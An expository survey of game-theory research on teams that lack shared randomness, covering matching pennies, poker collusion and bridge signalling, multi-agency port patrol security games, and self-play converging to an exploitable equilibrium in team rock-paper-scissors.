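In matching pennies, the change can be large even when the teams are large. Suppose the first two players to commit are both on team 1. At least one of two probabilities, that they both play heads or that they both play tails, is at most 1/4. Every member of team 2 can then pick the side those two are less likely to agree on. Team 2 wins with probability at least 3/4 and has an expected payoff of at least 1/2, whatever the rest of team 1 does and whenever they do it. If the first two players are both on team 2, team 1 gets an expected payoff of at least 1/2 in the same way.

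If the order of play opens with two members of team 1 followed by two members of team 2, four swaps of neighbours put the team 2 pair first. These swaps raise team 1's average payoff from −1/2 or lower to 1/2 or higher, so at least one of them raises it by 1/4 or more. For teams of 100, moving one whole team behind the other takes 10,000 swaps, and these four account for more than half of the total effect. So a large team can lose most of its chance of winning because the opponent knows how two of its members will play.

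Schulman and Vazirani construct another game in which the payoffs depend only on how many members of each team choose each side. Each team gains by leaning heavily to one side. Team 1 also gains when the two teams lean the same way, and team 2 gains when they lean opposite ways. The payoffs never exceed 1 in absolute value, and changing one member's choice changes them only slightly.

With 100 members per team, any one swap changes the average payoff by less than 0.008, and this bound is inversely proportional to team size. But a whole team that commits first still ends up at least 0.22 below the coordinated value of 0.

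The loss arises because independent choices average out. If 100 players each toss a fair coin, the number of heads will almost always be between 35 and 65, so the team rarely leans far toward heads or tails. For the team to lean further, its members need lopsided probabilities, and an opponent who knows those probabilities can predict which way the team will lean. With a shared signal, all 100 players could choose the same side without the opponent knowing which.

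### Team size and the opponent's knowledge

An opponent who has watched a team long enough to know its probabilities is in the same position as a team that commits last, even if both sides then act at the same moment. In matching pennies, this knowledge helps more against a larger team. It doesn't help against a single player with a fair coin, but against five independent players it raises the opponent's average payoff from 0 to 0.9375.

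A team can make itself harder to exploit by sharing randomness in small groups. Brice and colleagues studied larger versions of their game in which each pair of teammates shares a secret random number. With four teammates, the best strategy uses only two of the six numbers. The members split into two pairs, and each pair uses its number to decide whether both play heads or both play tails.

All four then agree on a given side with probability 1/4, compared with 1/16 if they mix independently. In the two-team game, this cuts the loss of a four-member team that commits first from 0.875 to 0.5, the same loss as for two independent players. The other four numbers don't help.

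Brice and colleagues conjecture that pairing up in this way is always best for teams with an even number of members, and that teams with an odd number should put three members in one group and pair up the rest. They verified this for up to seven players. Pairing roughly halves the effective size of the team, but the chance of agreement still shrinks exponentially as the team grows. A paired team of six agrees with probability 1/8 and loses 0.75 on average if it commits first.

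The theorem only limits the worst case, so larger teams don't have larger gaps in every game. Schulman and Vazirani note that their examples with large gaps are highly structured, and they leave open which natural conditions keep the gap small. *Correlated vs. Uncorrelated Randomness in Adversarial Congestion Team Games* (Orzech and Rinard, 2023) studies a family of games in which the loss grows much more slowly. In these games, a team of agents sends traffic between two places, and interceptors add a surcharge to some of the roads.

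Orzech and Rinard measure the loss as a ratio, the price of uncorrelation, and describe the defensive gap as its counterpart measured as a difference. In matching pennies, the ratio doubles with each extra team member, while the defensive gap approaches 1 and cannot exceed it.

For the traffic games, the ratio grows at most in proportion to the number of agents, and at most in proportion to the number of road segments that would have to close to cut the two places off from each other. Suppose five agents can use any of ten parallel roads, and one interceptor adds a heavy surcharge to one road. The team pays once for each road it uses, however many agents are on it. With shared randomness, the agents all take the same randomly chosen road. If they choose independently, they use about 4.1 different roads on average, and their expected cost is about 4.1 times as high.

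A matching game with five teammates and ten options has a ratio of 10,000. Orzech and Rinard attribute the difference to the interceptors, who can make a road more expensive but can't close it, so agents who fail to coordinate still arrive.

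## Partners with hidden cards: poker collusion and bridge

The teammates in matching pennies know the same facts and lack only a shared source of randomness. Each card partner also sees cards that the other doesn't, and the two aren't allowed to talk during play, so each has to guess what the other knows as well as what the other will do.

Researchers often study this problem in two settings. In poker, two players at a table of three can secretly agree to share their winnings, which makes them a team against the third. In bridge, after the bidding, one player (the declarer) plays both their own hand and their partner's, which lies face up on the table as the "dummy". The other two players, the defenders, try to stop the declarer from winning enough tricks. Each defender sees their own 13 cards and the dummy's 13, but not how the other 26 are split between their partner and the declarer.

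Bridge is far too large to solve exactly, so the measurements come from small poker games. In three-player Kuhn poker, each player puts one chip in the pot and gets one card. The players take turns checking or betting one chip, and once someone bets, the others call or fold. The highest card still in play wins. Leduc poker adds a second round of betting after a shared card is dealt face up, and a player who pairs that card beats anyone who doesn't.

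### Why the team forgets

In *Multi-Agent Coordination in Adversarial Environments through Signal Mediated Strategies*, Cacciamani, Celli and colleagues (2021) describe a coordinator who stands in for a team in a card game. The coordinator must forget the first partner's cards when playing the second partner's hand, and forget the second partner's cards when the turn passes back.

Game theorists call this imperfect recall. A person playing alone normally has perfect recall, meaning that they remember everything they have seen and done in the game. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that such a player can do as well by randomising separately at each decision as by randomly choosing a complete plan before play. For a forgetful player, randomly choosing a complete plan can be better, because it coordinates decisions that the player will make without remembering the earlier ones.

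A shared plan makes up for some forgetting but not all of it. If the second partner didn't see the first partner's move, they can look it up in the plan, but they can't look up outside information that only the first partner saw, such as a card or a move by the opponent, because nobody knew it when they wrote the plan. *Ex ante coordination in team games*, by Farina, Celli and colleagues, gives a small game of each sort. In one, an agreed plan lets the team do whatever a player with perfect recall could. In the other, the first partner sees the opponent's move, and no plan can fully pass it on to the second.

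Private cards also affect how hard it is to compute the best agreement between partners. In Goofspiel, players use identical hands of cards to bid for prizes that everyone can see, so chance gives neither partner private information. *Connecting Optimal Ex-Ante Collusion in Teams to Extensive-Form Correlation* (Farina, Celli and colleagues, 2021) showed that the best agreement for two partners in this game can be found in polynomial time. Poker and bridge deal private cards, and no polynomial-time method is known for them.

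### Two sheets in every envelope

In a card game, each sealed envelope from the first section holds one sheet per partner, listing an action for every card that partner might hold and every course the betting might take. In four-card Kuhn poker, each player can face 16 combinations of card and betting, with two actions in each, so there are 65,536 possible sheets per partner and about 4.3 billion pairs. Many pairs differ only in situations that never come up.

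The opponent may know what every envelope contains and the odds of drawing each, but not which one the team drew. If neither the opponent nor the team as a whole can gain by changing strategy, they are in a team-maxmin equilibrium with a coordination device (the secret draw), and the team gets its coordinated value. Celli and Gatti called the draw a correlation device. Farina and colleagues prefer "coordination" because in the usual theory of correlation each player needs an incentive to follow the recommendation, and partners who share their winnings don't need one.

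### A hand in which agreement changes the result

Carminati and colleagues give a small game that can be pictured with a card. One partner, the speaker, gets a card that is equally likely to be red or black and says "red" or "black" aloud, truthfully or not. The other partner (the guesser) and the opponent both hear this, and each then guesses the card's colour without hearing the other's answer. The team wins a point if the guesser is right and the opponent is wrong. Otherwise it loses a point.

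Suppose first that the partners have no secret signal. If the speaker always tells the truth, the opponent always guesses right too, so the team loses every time. If the speaker picks a word at random, the guesser and the opponent both guess blindly, and the team wins one time in four, for an average of −1/2.

A speaker who tells the truth only some of the time can't improve on this. Suppose that after hearing some word, the card is red with probability *p* and the guesser names red with probability *q*. The team wins with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) if the opponent names red, and *pq* if the opponent names black. The guesser's safest choice is *q* = 1 − *p*, which makes both probabilities *p*(1 − *p*). This is at most 1/4, and equals 1/4 only when *p* = 1/2, meaning the word gives no information about the card.

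If the partners have a fair coin that only they can see, they can use it to choose between two plans. In one, the speaker names the true colour and the guesser repeats it. In the other, the speaker names the wrong colour and the guesser reverses it. The guesser is always right, but the opponent hears a word that is true only half the time, and so guesses correctly only half the time. The team's average rises from −1/2 to 0.

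Private conversation would add nothing here, because the guesser already knows the card and an opponent can be right half the time by guessing at random. It did help in Celli and Gatti's guessing game, where the spy has no public move in which to hide a message.

### Signalling by play

In real card games, partners communicate through their cards and bets. Celli, Bongo and colleagues point out in *Coordination in Adversarial Sequential Team Games via Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that partners who have agreed how each will act in every situation can pass information "in the clear", through ordinary moves that everyone sees.

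Suppose a team in four-card Kuhn poker draws one of its agreed plans, in which the first partner bets with the 1 or the 4 and checks with the 2 or the 3. If the first partner bets, a second partner holding the 4 knows that the bettor has the 1. The opponent sees the same bet but doesn't know which plan the team drew, and a bet may mean something else in another plan.

Carminati and colleagues make this precise by imagining that the coordinator sees the betting but no private cards. The coordinator gives an instruction for every card the acting partner might hold, and the partner follows the one that matches. The coordinator then rules out the cards whose instructions differ from the action the partner took. The hands that the partners could still have make up the coordinator's belief. Nobody has to pass instructions during the game, because each partner can work through the same steps in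 their head from the shared plan.

Unlike a speaker choosing a word, a poker player who bets to tell a partner about a weak card has to risk a chip. The best plan for winning chips is therefore rarely the one that tells the partner the most.

Bridge defenders can often signal without weakening their hands. Partners can agree beforehand that when a defender follows suit with one of several worthless cards, a high one means "play this suit again". But the rules of bridge require partners to disclose their agreements, so the declarer can read the card as well. The defenders are then in the same position as the speaker and guesser without a coin. Their signals can still help them, because the same information may be more useful to one side than to the other. A defender choosing a suit to lead may badly need to know where the king is, while the declarer may have no way to use that information.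 This can't happen in the red-and-black game, where the card's colour is exactly as useful to the opponent as to the guesser.

Defenders can also gain a shared secret during play. If the declarer runs out of hearts, each defender can work out which hearts their partner has by ruling out those in their own hand, in the dummy and already played. The declarer knows which hearts the defenders hold between them but not who has which. The defenders could therefore agree that a high card is encouraging if the player on the declarer's left has the queen of hearts, and discouraging otherwise. Even a declarer who knows this rule may be unable to read the signal. Some bridge organisations ban such encrypted signals.

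### What the partners gain in poker

Farina and colleagues (2021) computed the most that two colluding players can guarantee with a limited number of envelopes. In each envelope, one partner's sheet fixes every action, while the other's may include instructions to randomise privately. With one envelope there is no shared draw, so the partners choose independently. The table gives the team's average gain in chips per hand.

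| Game | Opponent acts | One envelope | Two envelopes | Best agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, 4 cards | first | 0.0208 | 0.0379 | 0.0379 |
| | second | 0.0018 | 0.0246 | 0.0265 |
| | last | −0.0417 | −0.0417 | −0.0417 |
| Leduc, 3 ranks, 1 raise | first | 0.0326 | 0.1934 | 0.1987 |
| | second | 0.1333 | 0.1899 | 0.2530 |
| | last | 0.1461 | 0.1672 | 0.2148 |
| Leduc, 2 ranks, 2 raises | first | 0.2609 | 0.3767 | 0.5493 |
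| | second | 0.3125 | 0.5660 | 0.6284 |
| | last | 0.2609 | 0.3682 | 0.5155 |

The one-envelope figures may understate what independent partners can do, since one of them doesn't randomise. The gap between that column and the last is therefore the most that a shared draw can add. In Leduc poker with two raises, the draw could at most roughly double the team's winnings. With four ranks and the opponent acting last, the team's result is −0.0532 in the one-envelope column and 0.1073 in the last, so the draw may turn a loss into a gain. In four-card Kuhn poker with the opponent last, the draw adds nothing, and even perfect colluders lose a twenty-fourth of a chip per hand.

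Farina and colleagues conclude that two or three envelopes come close to the best agreement. This holds in Kuhn poker and in Goofspiel, where two are enough. In Leduc poker, a team with two envelopes can win about a quarter less than it would with the best agreement, as happens in the three-rank game when the opponent acts second.

Their earlier paper reported a payoff of −0.0223 for four-rank Leduc with the opponent playing last, where the exact value is 0.1073. The earlier figure came from playing the two sides' average strategies against each other after 1,000 rounds of an approximate method. It isn't the payoff the team can guarantee, and the 2021 figures supersede it.

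#### Partners who can show each other their cards

Celli and Gatti measured the value of private communication during play only in random games. For the smallest poker games, a short argument establishes its value.

In three-card Kuhn poker, the three players hold all the cards. An opponent with the top card can call any bet and win at least the two chips the partners put in at the start. With either of the other cards, the opponent can check or fold and lose only one chip. The opponent therefore at least breaks even on average, and no amount of communication can take the team above zero. The team already gets zero with a single envelope, so all three levels of communication are worth the same.

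In four-card Kuhn poker with the opponent last, partners who can see each other's cards break even. They secure an average of at least zero as follows, with the second partner making any bet after the first has checked:

- With the 4 and either the 1 or the 2, they bet.
- With the 3 and the 4, they check, and call if the opponent bets.
- With the 1 and the 2, they bluff half the time, and otherwise check and fold.
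- With the 3 and a lower card, they check, and call a bet half the time.

Whenever the opponent stays in against a team that can win, the partner with the higher card stays in too. The opponent can always bet or call with the 4, call half the time with the 3, and fold the 1 and the 2 to any bet but bluff with them one time in four after two checks. This strategy holds the team's average winnings to zero. Sharing cards is therefore worth 1/24 of a chip per hand in this game, while sharing a coin flip is worth nothing.

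#### Teams on both sides

Until 2022, experiments almost always pitted a team against a single opponent. In *Team Correlated Equilibria in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games via Tree Decompositions*, Zhang and Sandholm solved the first games with at least two players on each side. In four-player Kuhn poker with five cards, the pair that acts first loses 0.037 chips per hand to the pair that acts last when both pairs agree on the best plans beforehand. In a four-player version of Leduc poker, the pair that acts first wins 0.147.

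They also solved liar's dice, in which players bid on how many of the hidden dice show a given face until someone challenges the last bid. With six players and two-sided dice, five colluders gain 0.333 per game on average from one opponent. Four gain 0.265 from two opponents, and three gain only 0.072 from the other three.

### Why the best plan is hard to find

Partners have to settle all their choices together, because the first partner's best play with a weak card depends on what the second will do with every card the second might hold, and the second's choices depend on the first's in the same way. A player with perfect recall, by contrast, can work backwards from the end of the game and settle each decision separately.

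Finding a team's best joint reply is NP-hard even if the opponent's strategy is known and fixed, so no known method is fast in every case. Zhang and Sandholm note that the difficulty remains when there is no opponent, only two partners with different information trying to help each other.

If teammates can communicate freely and privately during play, the problem disappears, because the team then has perfect recall and a linear program solves the game quickly. With an hour per game, Celli and Gatti solved random games with more than 16,000 possible endings when teammates could communicate this way, but only about 2,000 when they had to agree on a plan beforehand.

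Finding the best strategies is harder still when teammates randomize independently. Carminati and colleagues proved that when both sides are forgetful teams, finding the best agreement is Δ₂ᴾ-complete, while finding the best independent strategies is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. A computer that could instantly answer any question in NP could find the best agreement quickly, but probably not the best independent strategies.

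### Methods up to 2026

Celli and Gatti's method, column generation, avoids writing out all the envelopes:

1. Start with one joint plan.
2. Compute the best odds for drawing among the plans found so far, and the opponent's best strategy against them.
3. Find the joint plan that does best against that strategy.
4. If it is already in the collection, stop. Otherwise add it and return to step 2.

They proved that there is always a best agreement that needs no more envelopes than the opponent has sequences of moves, where sequences also differ by what the opponent knew at each move. In the three-rank Goofspiel game, that bound is 1,630, though two envelopes suffice. The slow part is step 3, the NP-hard search for a best reply.

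Farina and colleagues' first method, fictitious team-play, fixes one partner's complete plan at the start. The other partner then has an ordinary player's memory, and the two sides repeatedly reply to each other's average past play. On nine-card Leduc poker, it took about an hour and a half to come within 0.21 chips of the exact solution, which is 1% of the game's 21-chip payoff range but about as much as the team's entire gain. Their 2021 version of column generation builds the team's strategy from pairs of plans, one for each partner. It lets one plan in each pair include private randomising, so a single pair can replace several fixed ones. It solved the same game exactly in 2 minutes 23 seconds.

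Zhang and Sandholm group the situations in the game by what the partners know in common, list the possible plans within each group, and require the plans of neighbouring groups to match where the groups overlap. A single linear program then finds the best strategy that meets these requirements, without a search for best replies. Carminati and colleagues build a graph from the coordinator's beliefs and merge identical beliefs reached through different courses of play. For eight-card Kuhn poker, a game tree built from the beliefs has about 618 million nodes, while the merged graph for the colluding pair has 1.8 million. A standard learning method for two-player poker can run directly on the graph.

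The next table compares these two approaches with a refined version of column generation for two colluders against an opponent who acts last. "Private possibilities" means the number of different cards or die faces each partner might hold, summed over both partners.

| Game | Positions in the game | Private possibilities | Column generation | Zhang and Sandholm | Carminati and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
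| Leduc, 3 ranks, 1 raise | 12,688 | 6 | 46 s | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Liar's dice, four-sided | 524,225 | 8 | 3 h 19 min | 10 min | 2.5 min |
| Leduc, 2 ranks, 5 raises | 1,299,005 | 4 | over 6 h | 3.5 min | 43 s |
| Kuhn, 12 cards | 33,001 | 24 | 1.4 s | out of memory | out of memory |

The research groups used different computers, so small differences in time mean little. But both newer methods fail on twelve-card Kuhn poker, in the bottom row, though it is about 40 times smaller than the Leduc game above it. The computation they need grows exponentially with how much each partner knows that the other doesn't, and only moderately with the size of the game. Column generation can handle twelve-card Kuhn because it builds up a few plans at a time. Carminati and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches.

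By the same count, each team in four-player Texas hold'em played in pairs has up to 2,652 private possibilities, since each player has one of 1,326 possible two-card hands. In bridge, 39 cards remain hidden once the dummy is on the table, and each defender could hold any of about 8.1 billion hands.

*Beyond Bayesian Nash* (Aggarwal and How, 2026) describes exact solution as intractable for games with very large strategy spaces and lists the approximations in use. Some build up a small set of strategies by adding best replies, much like column generation. Others adapt the learning methods that solved two-player poker. Still others train neural networks by trial and error, sometimes giving every partner's network the same random signal before play begins.

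## Port patrols by agencies that do not synchronise

Unlike defenders in bridge, who can't talk during play, agencies that guard the same port can talk freely, but they may still plan their patrols separately. In *Defender (Mis)coordination in Security Games* (2013), Jiang, Procaccia and colleagues calculated how much protection is lost as a result. They cite the port of New York, where the US Coast Guard and several police departments each schedule their own boats, and Boston, where the defenders also don't fully synchronise. They describe the separate scheduling in New York as well known but give no records of how often the boats overlap, so it is an assumption in their work.

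The model is a security game with a set of targets, a set of resources such as boats, and one attacker. Each boat has a list of possible trips and covers every target on the trip it makes. A second boat at the same target adds no protection. The defenders choose the probability of each trip. By watching, the attacker learns how often each target is covered, but not where the boats will be on a given day, and then strikes the target with the best expected payoff.

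Jiang and colleagues assume that all the agencies value the targets the same way, so the agencies form a team. The attacker may value the targets differently, which means that many of these games are not zero-sum.

### Two boats and three targets

The smallest example is a harbour with a north dock, a bridge and a south dock. One agency's boat can guard the north dock or the bridge, and the other's can guard the bridge or the south dock. An attack succeeds only if no boat is guarding the target, and all three targets are worth the same.

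If the agencies schedule jointly, they can guard two of the three targets, chosen at random each day. Each target is then guarded two days in three, so an attack succeeds one time in three.

Suppose the agencies randomise independently, and each boat stays at its own dock with probability *p*. Each dock is then open with probability 1 − *p*, and the bridge is open with probability *p*², when both boats are at their docks. The attacker picks the target more likely to be open, so the agencies do best by making the two probabilities equal. This gives *p* = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618, and an attack succeeds 38.2% of the time.

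The extra risk comes from the 14.6% of days when both boats go to the bridge and leave both docks open. The joint schedule never leaves more than one target open.

The agencies do even worse if each randomises separately, using its own odds from the joint schedule. Under that schedule, each boat is at its dock two days in three. When the agencies draw separately, both boats are at their docks four days in nine, so the attacker strikes the bridge.

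### The price of miscoordination

Jiang and colleagues divide the defenders' payoff under the best joint schedule by their payoff under the best separate schedules. The price of miscoordination is the largest value of this ratio in a given class of games. It is the price of uncorrelation applied to patrols. In the three-target harbour, the ratio is 1.078.

When targets differ in value, there is no limit to the ratio between what the defenders get with a joint schedule and what they get by drawing their positions separately. Suppose the bridge is so attractive to the attacker, and its loss so bad for the defenders, that they can never leave it open. The defenders get 0 if the attacker strikes the bridge, 19 if the attacker strikes a guarded dock and 1 if the dock is open. With a joint schedule, the boats take turns at the bridge and the free boat guards its own dock, so each dock is guarded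 half the time and the defenders average 10. With separate draws, one boat must always stay at the bridge, because otherwise both would sometimes be away. Its dock is then always open, and the defenders get 1. The ratio here is 10, and it grows without limit as 19 is replaced with larger numbers.

When all targets are identical, the price is at most e/(e − 1), or about 1.582. The proof converts a joint schedule into separate ones:

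1. Take the best joint schedule and cancel any duplicate visits, so that no two agencies cover the same target at once. This loses no protection.
2. Let each agency keep its own odds from that schedule but draw separately.
3. If a target had cover with probability *c* under the joint schedule, it now has cover with probability at least 1 − e⁻ᶜ, which is never less than about 63% of *c*.

The price of miscoordination is also at least 4/3 when the targets are identical. To prove this, Jiang and colleagues extend the three-target harbour into a long shoreline with one more target than boats. Each boat can guard either of two neighbouring targets. A joint schedule can leave exactly one randomly chosen target open each day, so with ten boats each target is guarded ten days in eleven on average.

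Separate schedules can't cover every target three-quarters of the time, however many boats there are. Only the first boat can reach the first target, so it would have to spend at least three-quarters of its time there, leaving less than half for the second target. The second boat would then have to spend at least half its time at the second target, because two independent boats that are each there less than half the time cover it less than three-quarters of the time. The same reasoning applies to each boat along the shore, so the last boat has at most half its time left for the last target, which no other boat can reach.

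### The price of sequential commitment

Even the best separate schedules take some cooperation, since the agencies must choose their odds together. Jiang and colleagues therefore also consider agencies that plan one after another. The first chooses the best schedule for a port that it alone protects. Each later agency takes the earlier schedules into account but ignores any agencies still to come. The price of sequential commitment compares the best joint schedule with the result of this process, under either the best or the worst order of agencies. (In the two-team matching-pennies game, whole teams committed in turn; here the members of one team do.)

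The loss from failing to synchronise can be large even when all targets are identical. Suppose a harbour has nine piers on each side. Each agency has one boat that can either tour all nine piers on its own side or check one pier on the other side. If each boat stays on its own side, all 18 piers are always covered.

The first agency plans as if it were alone, so it can't ignore the far side. It does best by choosing evenly among its ten possible trips, which covers each pier one day in ten. The second agency sees that all the piers have equal cover and does the same. Each pier is then covered only 19% of the time, so the joint schedule is more than five times as good.

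Unless the agencies agree that each will cover its own side of the port, they are stuck, much like a team at a local equilibrium. Against an attacker who strikes the least protected pier, neither agency can raise the lowest level of protection by changing only its own patrol probabilities.

With *k* piers on each side, the price of miscoordination is at least (*k* + 1)/2. Jiang and colleagues prove that it can't exceed about 1.58*k* when the targets are identical, every agency can reach every target and no agency can cover more than *k* at once. Agencies whose boats can cover many targets in one trip can therefore lose the most by planning alone.

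### Simulated patrols on a map of Boston

Jiang and colleagues simulated two agencies with one boat each on a map of Boston's harbour to see how large the losses might be in a realistic port. The boats started from different bases, spent two units of time checking each target and had to return within a time limit. The map and travel times came from the real port, but they drew the target values at random, 100 times for each setting.

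They drew the target values in two ways. In one, all the values came from the same range. In the other, the targets that both boats would need to protect were far more attractive to the attacker than the rest, as in the bridge example. The table gives the average ratio at the time limit where it was highest, and roughly what share of the joint schedule's value the agencies lost.

| Target values | How the agencies plan | Ratio | Share lost |
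|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Choose odds together, draw separately | 1.038 | 4% |
| Similar | One after another, worst order | 1.749 | 43% |
| Very unequal | Choose odds together, draw separately | 1.434 | 30% |
| Very unequal | One after another, worst order | 3.347 | 70% |

These percentages measure value on a scale that starts near the worst possible outcome, so a 30% loss doesn't mean 30% more successful attacks. They cover only two boats, because larger cases took too long to compute.

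The losses were smaller when the time limit was short, because the boats had few targets in common, and when it was long, because they could protect everything without much planning. The agencies generally did better when one particular agency planned first, and always using that order avoided the worst losses.

### What the patrol records show

Real patrol data from Boston cover only one agency, the Coast Guard. *PROTECT* (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012) describes software that the Coast Guard has used there since April 2011 to randomise its patrols. The software treats the Coast Guard as the only defender, so the data can't show what the agencies lose by scheduling separately.

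They do show that patrols planned by people can be predictable. Before the software arrived, visits dipped on the second day of the week and peaked on the fifth, and the more valuable areas sometimes had fewer visits than less valuable ones. Afterwards the weekly dip disappeared and the valuable areas had steady cover. A Coast Guard team playing attackers judged that deterrence had improved. Crews also began to report illicit activity, with no documented reports before, although the Coast Guard had added no boats.

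An and colleagues take the new reports as evidence that the software works. But the Coast Guard also redrew its patrol areas and gave crews new guidance during this period, and the comparison has no control port, so the software may not be the only reason for the improvement.

Coordination between agencies is less well documented. According to the US Coast Guard's project description *Interagency Operations Center*, a 2006 law required the government to set up centres in key ports where agencies could plan operations together. The centres were to use a shared information system called WatchKeeper. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that more than 80% of the port partners with access to WatchKeeper did not log on between July and September 2011. The Coast Guard then stopped collecting the figures.

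More recently, GAO found that Coast Guard and customs units at 16 field sites generally followed good practice in working together, for example by lending staff to board vessels. GAO looked at ships and cargo rather than patrol schedules, so its findings don't show whether any port draws its patrols jointly.

### What joint scheduling would take

The most effective remedy is to pool all the boats and let a single program schedule them. Jiang and colleagues think this is unrealistic for organisations as independent as the New York Police Department and the Coast Guard.

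In principle, the agencies could keep control of their own boats and use a secret shared signal to pick each day's joint schedule. But each agency would have to follow its part of the schedule. An and colleagues note that the Coast Guard sometimes pulls crews off patrol for other duties, and a missing boat would leave a gap that the other agency doesn't know about.

A lighter remedy is to choose the odds together and still draw separately. In the Boston simulations this removed most of the loss from planning in sequence, and it left almost none when the targets had similar values. A 2017 study of police patrols by Basilico, Celli and colleagues, *Coordinating Multiple Defensive Resources in Patrolling Games with Alarm Systems*, points the same way. An alarm tells the patrols that an attack has begun but not where, and each patrol must choose a route. The researchers generated maps with 20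 to 120 targets, after consulting experts from the Italian National Police, and compared three arrangements:

- A control room draws all the routes together and sends them out by radio.
- The patrols choose their odds together beforehand but draw their routes separately.
- Each patrol plans as if it were the only one.

Agencies that chose their odds together but drew their patrols separately did almost as well as with a control room, while planning alone was "extremely inefficient". The comparison is exact only on the smaller maps, because the programs ran out of time on the larger ones. Basilico and colleagues also warn that the small loss from separate draws doesn't carry over to games in general. The bridge example shows why, since choosing the odds together isn't enough when two agencies share a target that they can never leave open.

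### Agencies with different priorities

Local police may care most about shops and residents, while a federal agency may care most about federal buildings. Agencies that value targets differently are not a team, and later work found that these differences make coordination much harder.

*Stackelberg Security Games with Multiple Uncoordinated Defenders* (Gan, Elkind and Wooldridge, 2018) shows that such agencies may have no equilibrium. When several targets tempt the attacker equally, an agency can steer the attack towards the one it minds least by guarding that target slightly less. The smaller the reduction, the better for the agency, but with no reduction the attacker may go elsewhere, so there may be no best choice. This difficulty is mostly technical, because if every agency prefers attacks to fail, there are always schedules under which no agency can gain more than a tiny amount by changing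 its own.

Trips that cover several targets can cause a more serious problem, because the agencies' schedules may never settle. Song, Ling and Fang (2023), in *Multi-defender Security Games with Schedules*, describe a two-by-two grid of targets where one agency patrols rows and the other patrols columns. In their model, patrols can't stop an attack but can divert it. One agency would rather the attack fall on one diagonal, and the other prefers the opposite diagonal. Whichever target the attacker picks, one agency can gain by shifting its patrols to push the attack onto a target it prefers. Song and colleagues proved that an equilibrium always exists for two agencies if each may skip targets on its route.

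Pooling the boats doesn't resolve the conflict either. In *Mechanism Design for Defense Coordination in Security Games*, Gan, Elkind and colleagues (2020) looked for a rule that would turn each agency's stated priorities into a joint schedule. They proved that with three or more targets, the only rules that give agencies no reason to misstate their priorities are those that always follow the wishes of one particular agency. Such a rule can leave another agency worse off than if it had stayed out. If the agencies' priorities are already known, a rule can avoid waste and leave every agency at least as well off as in its worst uncoordinated equilibrium. But no rule can do both and also ensure that each agency wants to carry out its part of the schedule.

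A coordinator could instead change the agencies' incentives. *Coordinating Followers to Reach Better Equilibria* (2021) models a coordinator who promises to reimburse an agency for part of its loss if an attacker strikes certain targets while they are unguarded. The agency then has less reason to guard those targets and concentrates on others, which reduces overlapping patrols. The agencies still schedule their own boats, but someone has to pay for the reimbursements.

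## Team rock-paper-scissors: how self-play ends at an exploitable equilibrium

Two agencies that coordinate their port patrols badly can meet and redraw their schedules, but programs that learn by self-play usually have no way to revise their strategy together. Each player adjusts its own choices to what the others are currently doing, and the team's strategy is the result of those separate adjustments. Xu and colleagues use a version of rock-paper-scissors for two teams of two to show that this process can end at an exploitable equilibrium.

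Each player chooses 0 or 1. A team plays Rock if both members choose 0, Scissors if both choose 1, and Paper if they differ. (One sentence of the paper swaps Paper and Scissors, but the paper's argument only works with this mapping.) The usual rules decide the result. The winning team gets 1, the losing team gets −1, and a tie gives both teams 0.

### Why nobody leaves Scissors

If all four players choose 1, both teams play Scissors and tie. A player who switches to 0 turns their team's move into Paper, which loses to Scissors. No single player gains by switching, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if both teammates switch, their team plays Rock and wins, so the equilibrium is only local. Its team exploitability is 2, the maximum in this game, because each team could gain 1 if both its players switched.

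Learning programs usually change their probabilities a little at a time instead of switching actions outright. Suppose the teammates independently choose 0 with probabilities *p* and *q*, and their opponents always play Scissors. The team plays Rock with probability *pq* and Paper with probability *p* + *q* − 2*pq*, so its average payoff is 3*pq* − *p* − *q*.

If the first member raises *p* slightly, the payoff changes by 3*q* − 1 times the increase, so raising *p* helps only if the partner already chooses 0 more than a third of the time. Near Scissors, *p* and *q* are both close to zero, so each member does best by going back to 1.

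Changing strategy together doesn't help at first either. If both members use the same probability *p*, the team's payoff is 3*p*² − 2*p*. This falls from 0 to −1/3 as *p* rises to 1/3, and is positive only once *p* passes 2/3, so a team that shifts gradually from Scissors to Rock loses on average for the first two-thirds of the way.

### Why self-play gets there in the first place

In this game, self-play moves toward Scissors from every starting point, which makes the difficulty of leaving it more important. A short calculation shows why self-play moves this way.

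In self-play the opponents are copies of the team, so they use the same *p* and *q*. The first member's gain from choosing 1 instead of 0 depends on the partner's choice. If the partner chooses 0, the team's move changes from Rock to Paper. This gains 1 against Rock or Paper and loses 2 against Scissors, for an average gain of 1 − 3*S*, where *S* is the chance that the opponents play Scissors. If the partner chooses 1, the team's move changes from Paper to Scissors, for an average gain of 1 − 3*R*, where *R* is the chance that the opponents play Rock.

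Here *S* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) and *R* = *pq*. Weighting the two cases by *q* and 1 − *q* gives an overall gain of 1 − 3*q*(1 − *q*). Since *q*(1 − *q*) is at most 1/4, the gain is at least 1/4. Each member therefore does better by choosing 1 more often, whatever the current probabilities, until the team always plays Scissors.

Self-play ends at this equilibrium because teammates randomise separately. They often mismatch, which makes their team play Paper. Scissors beats Paper, so both teams move towards Scissors. Once everyone plays Scissors, there is no Paper left to beat, but neither teammate can switch alone without causing a mismatch and losing with Paper.

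In Xu and colleagues' experiment, every method started with the team playing Rock and trained for 30,000 steps. Self-play moved to Scissors and stayed there, as did fictitious self-play, in which a policy also trains against its own past versions. Other starting points changed the path of training but not the final result.

Training made these teams easier to beat. Two teammates who toss fair coins lose 0.25 per game on average to their worst opponent, a team that always plays Scissors. After self-play, they lose 1 per game to a team that always plays Rock. This weakness doesn't show up in the training games, because two teams stuck at Scissors tie every time, and two perfect teams would also average 0 against each other. It appears only against an opponent whose members can coordinate their moves.

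### The ideal mix needs a shared signal

Rock is no safer than Scissors once the opponent adapts. As in the ordinary game, a team is safe only if it plays each move a third of the time.

Teammates who randomise separately can't play Rock, Paper and Scissors with probability 1/3 each. They would need *pq* = 1/3 for Rock and (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 1/3 for Scissors. These equations imply *p* + *q* = 1, but then *pq* is at most 1/4.

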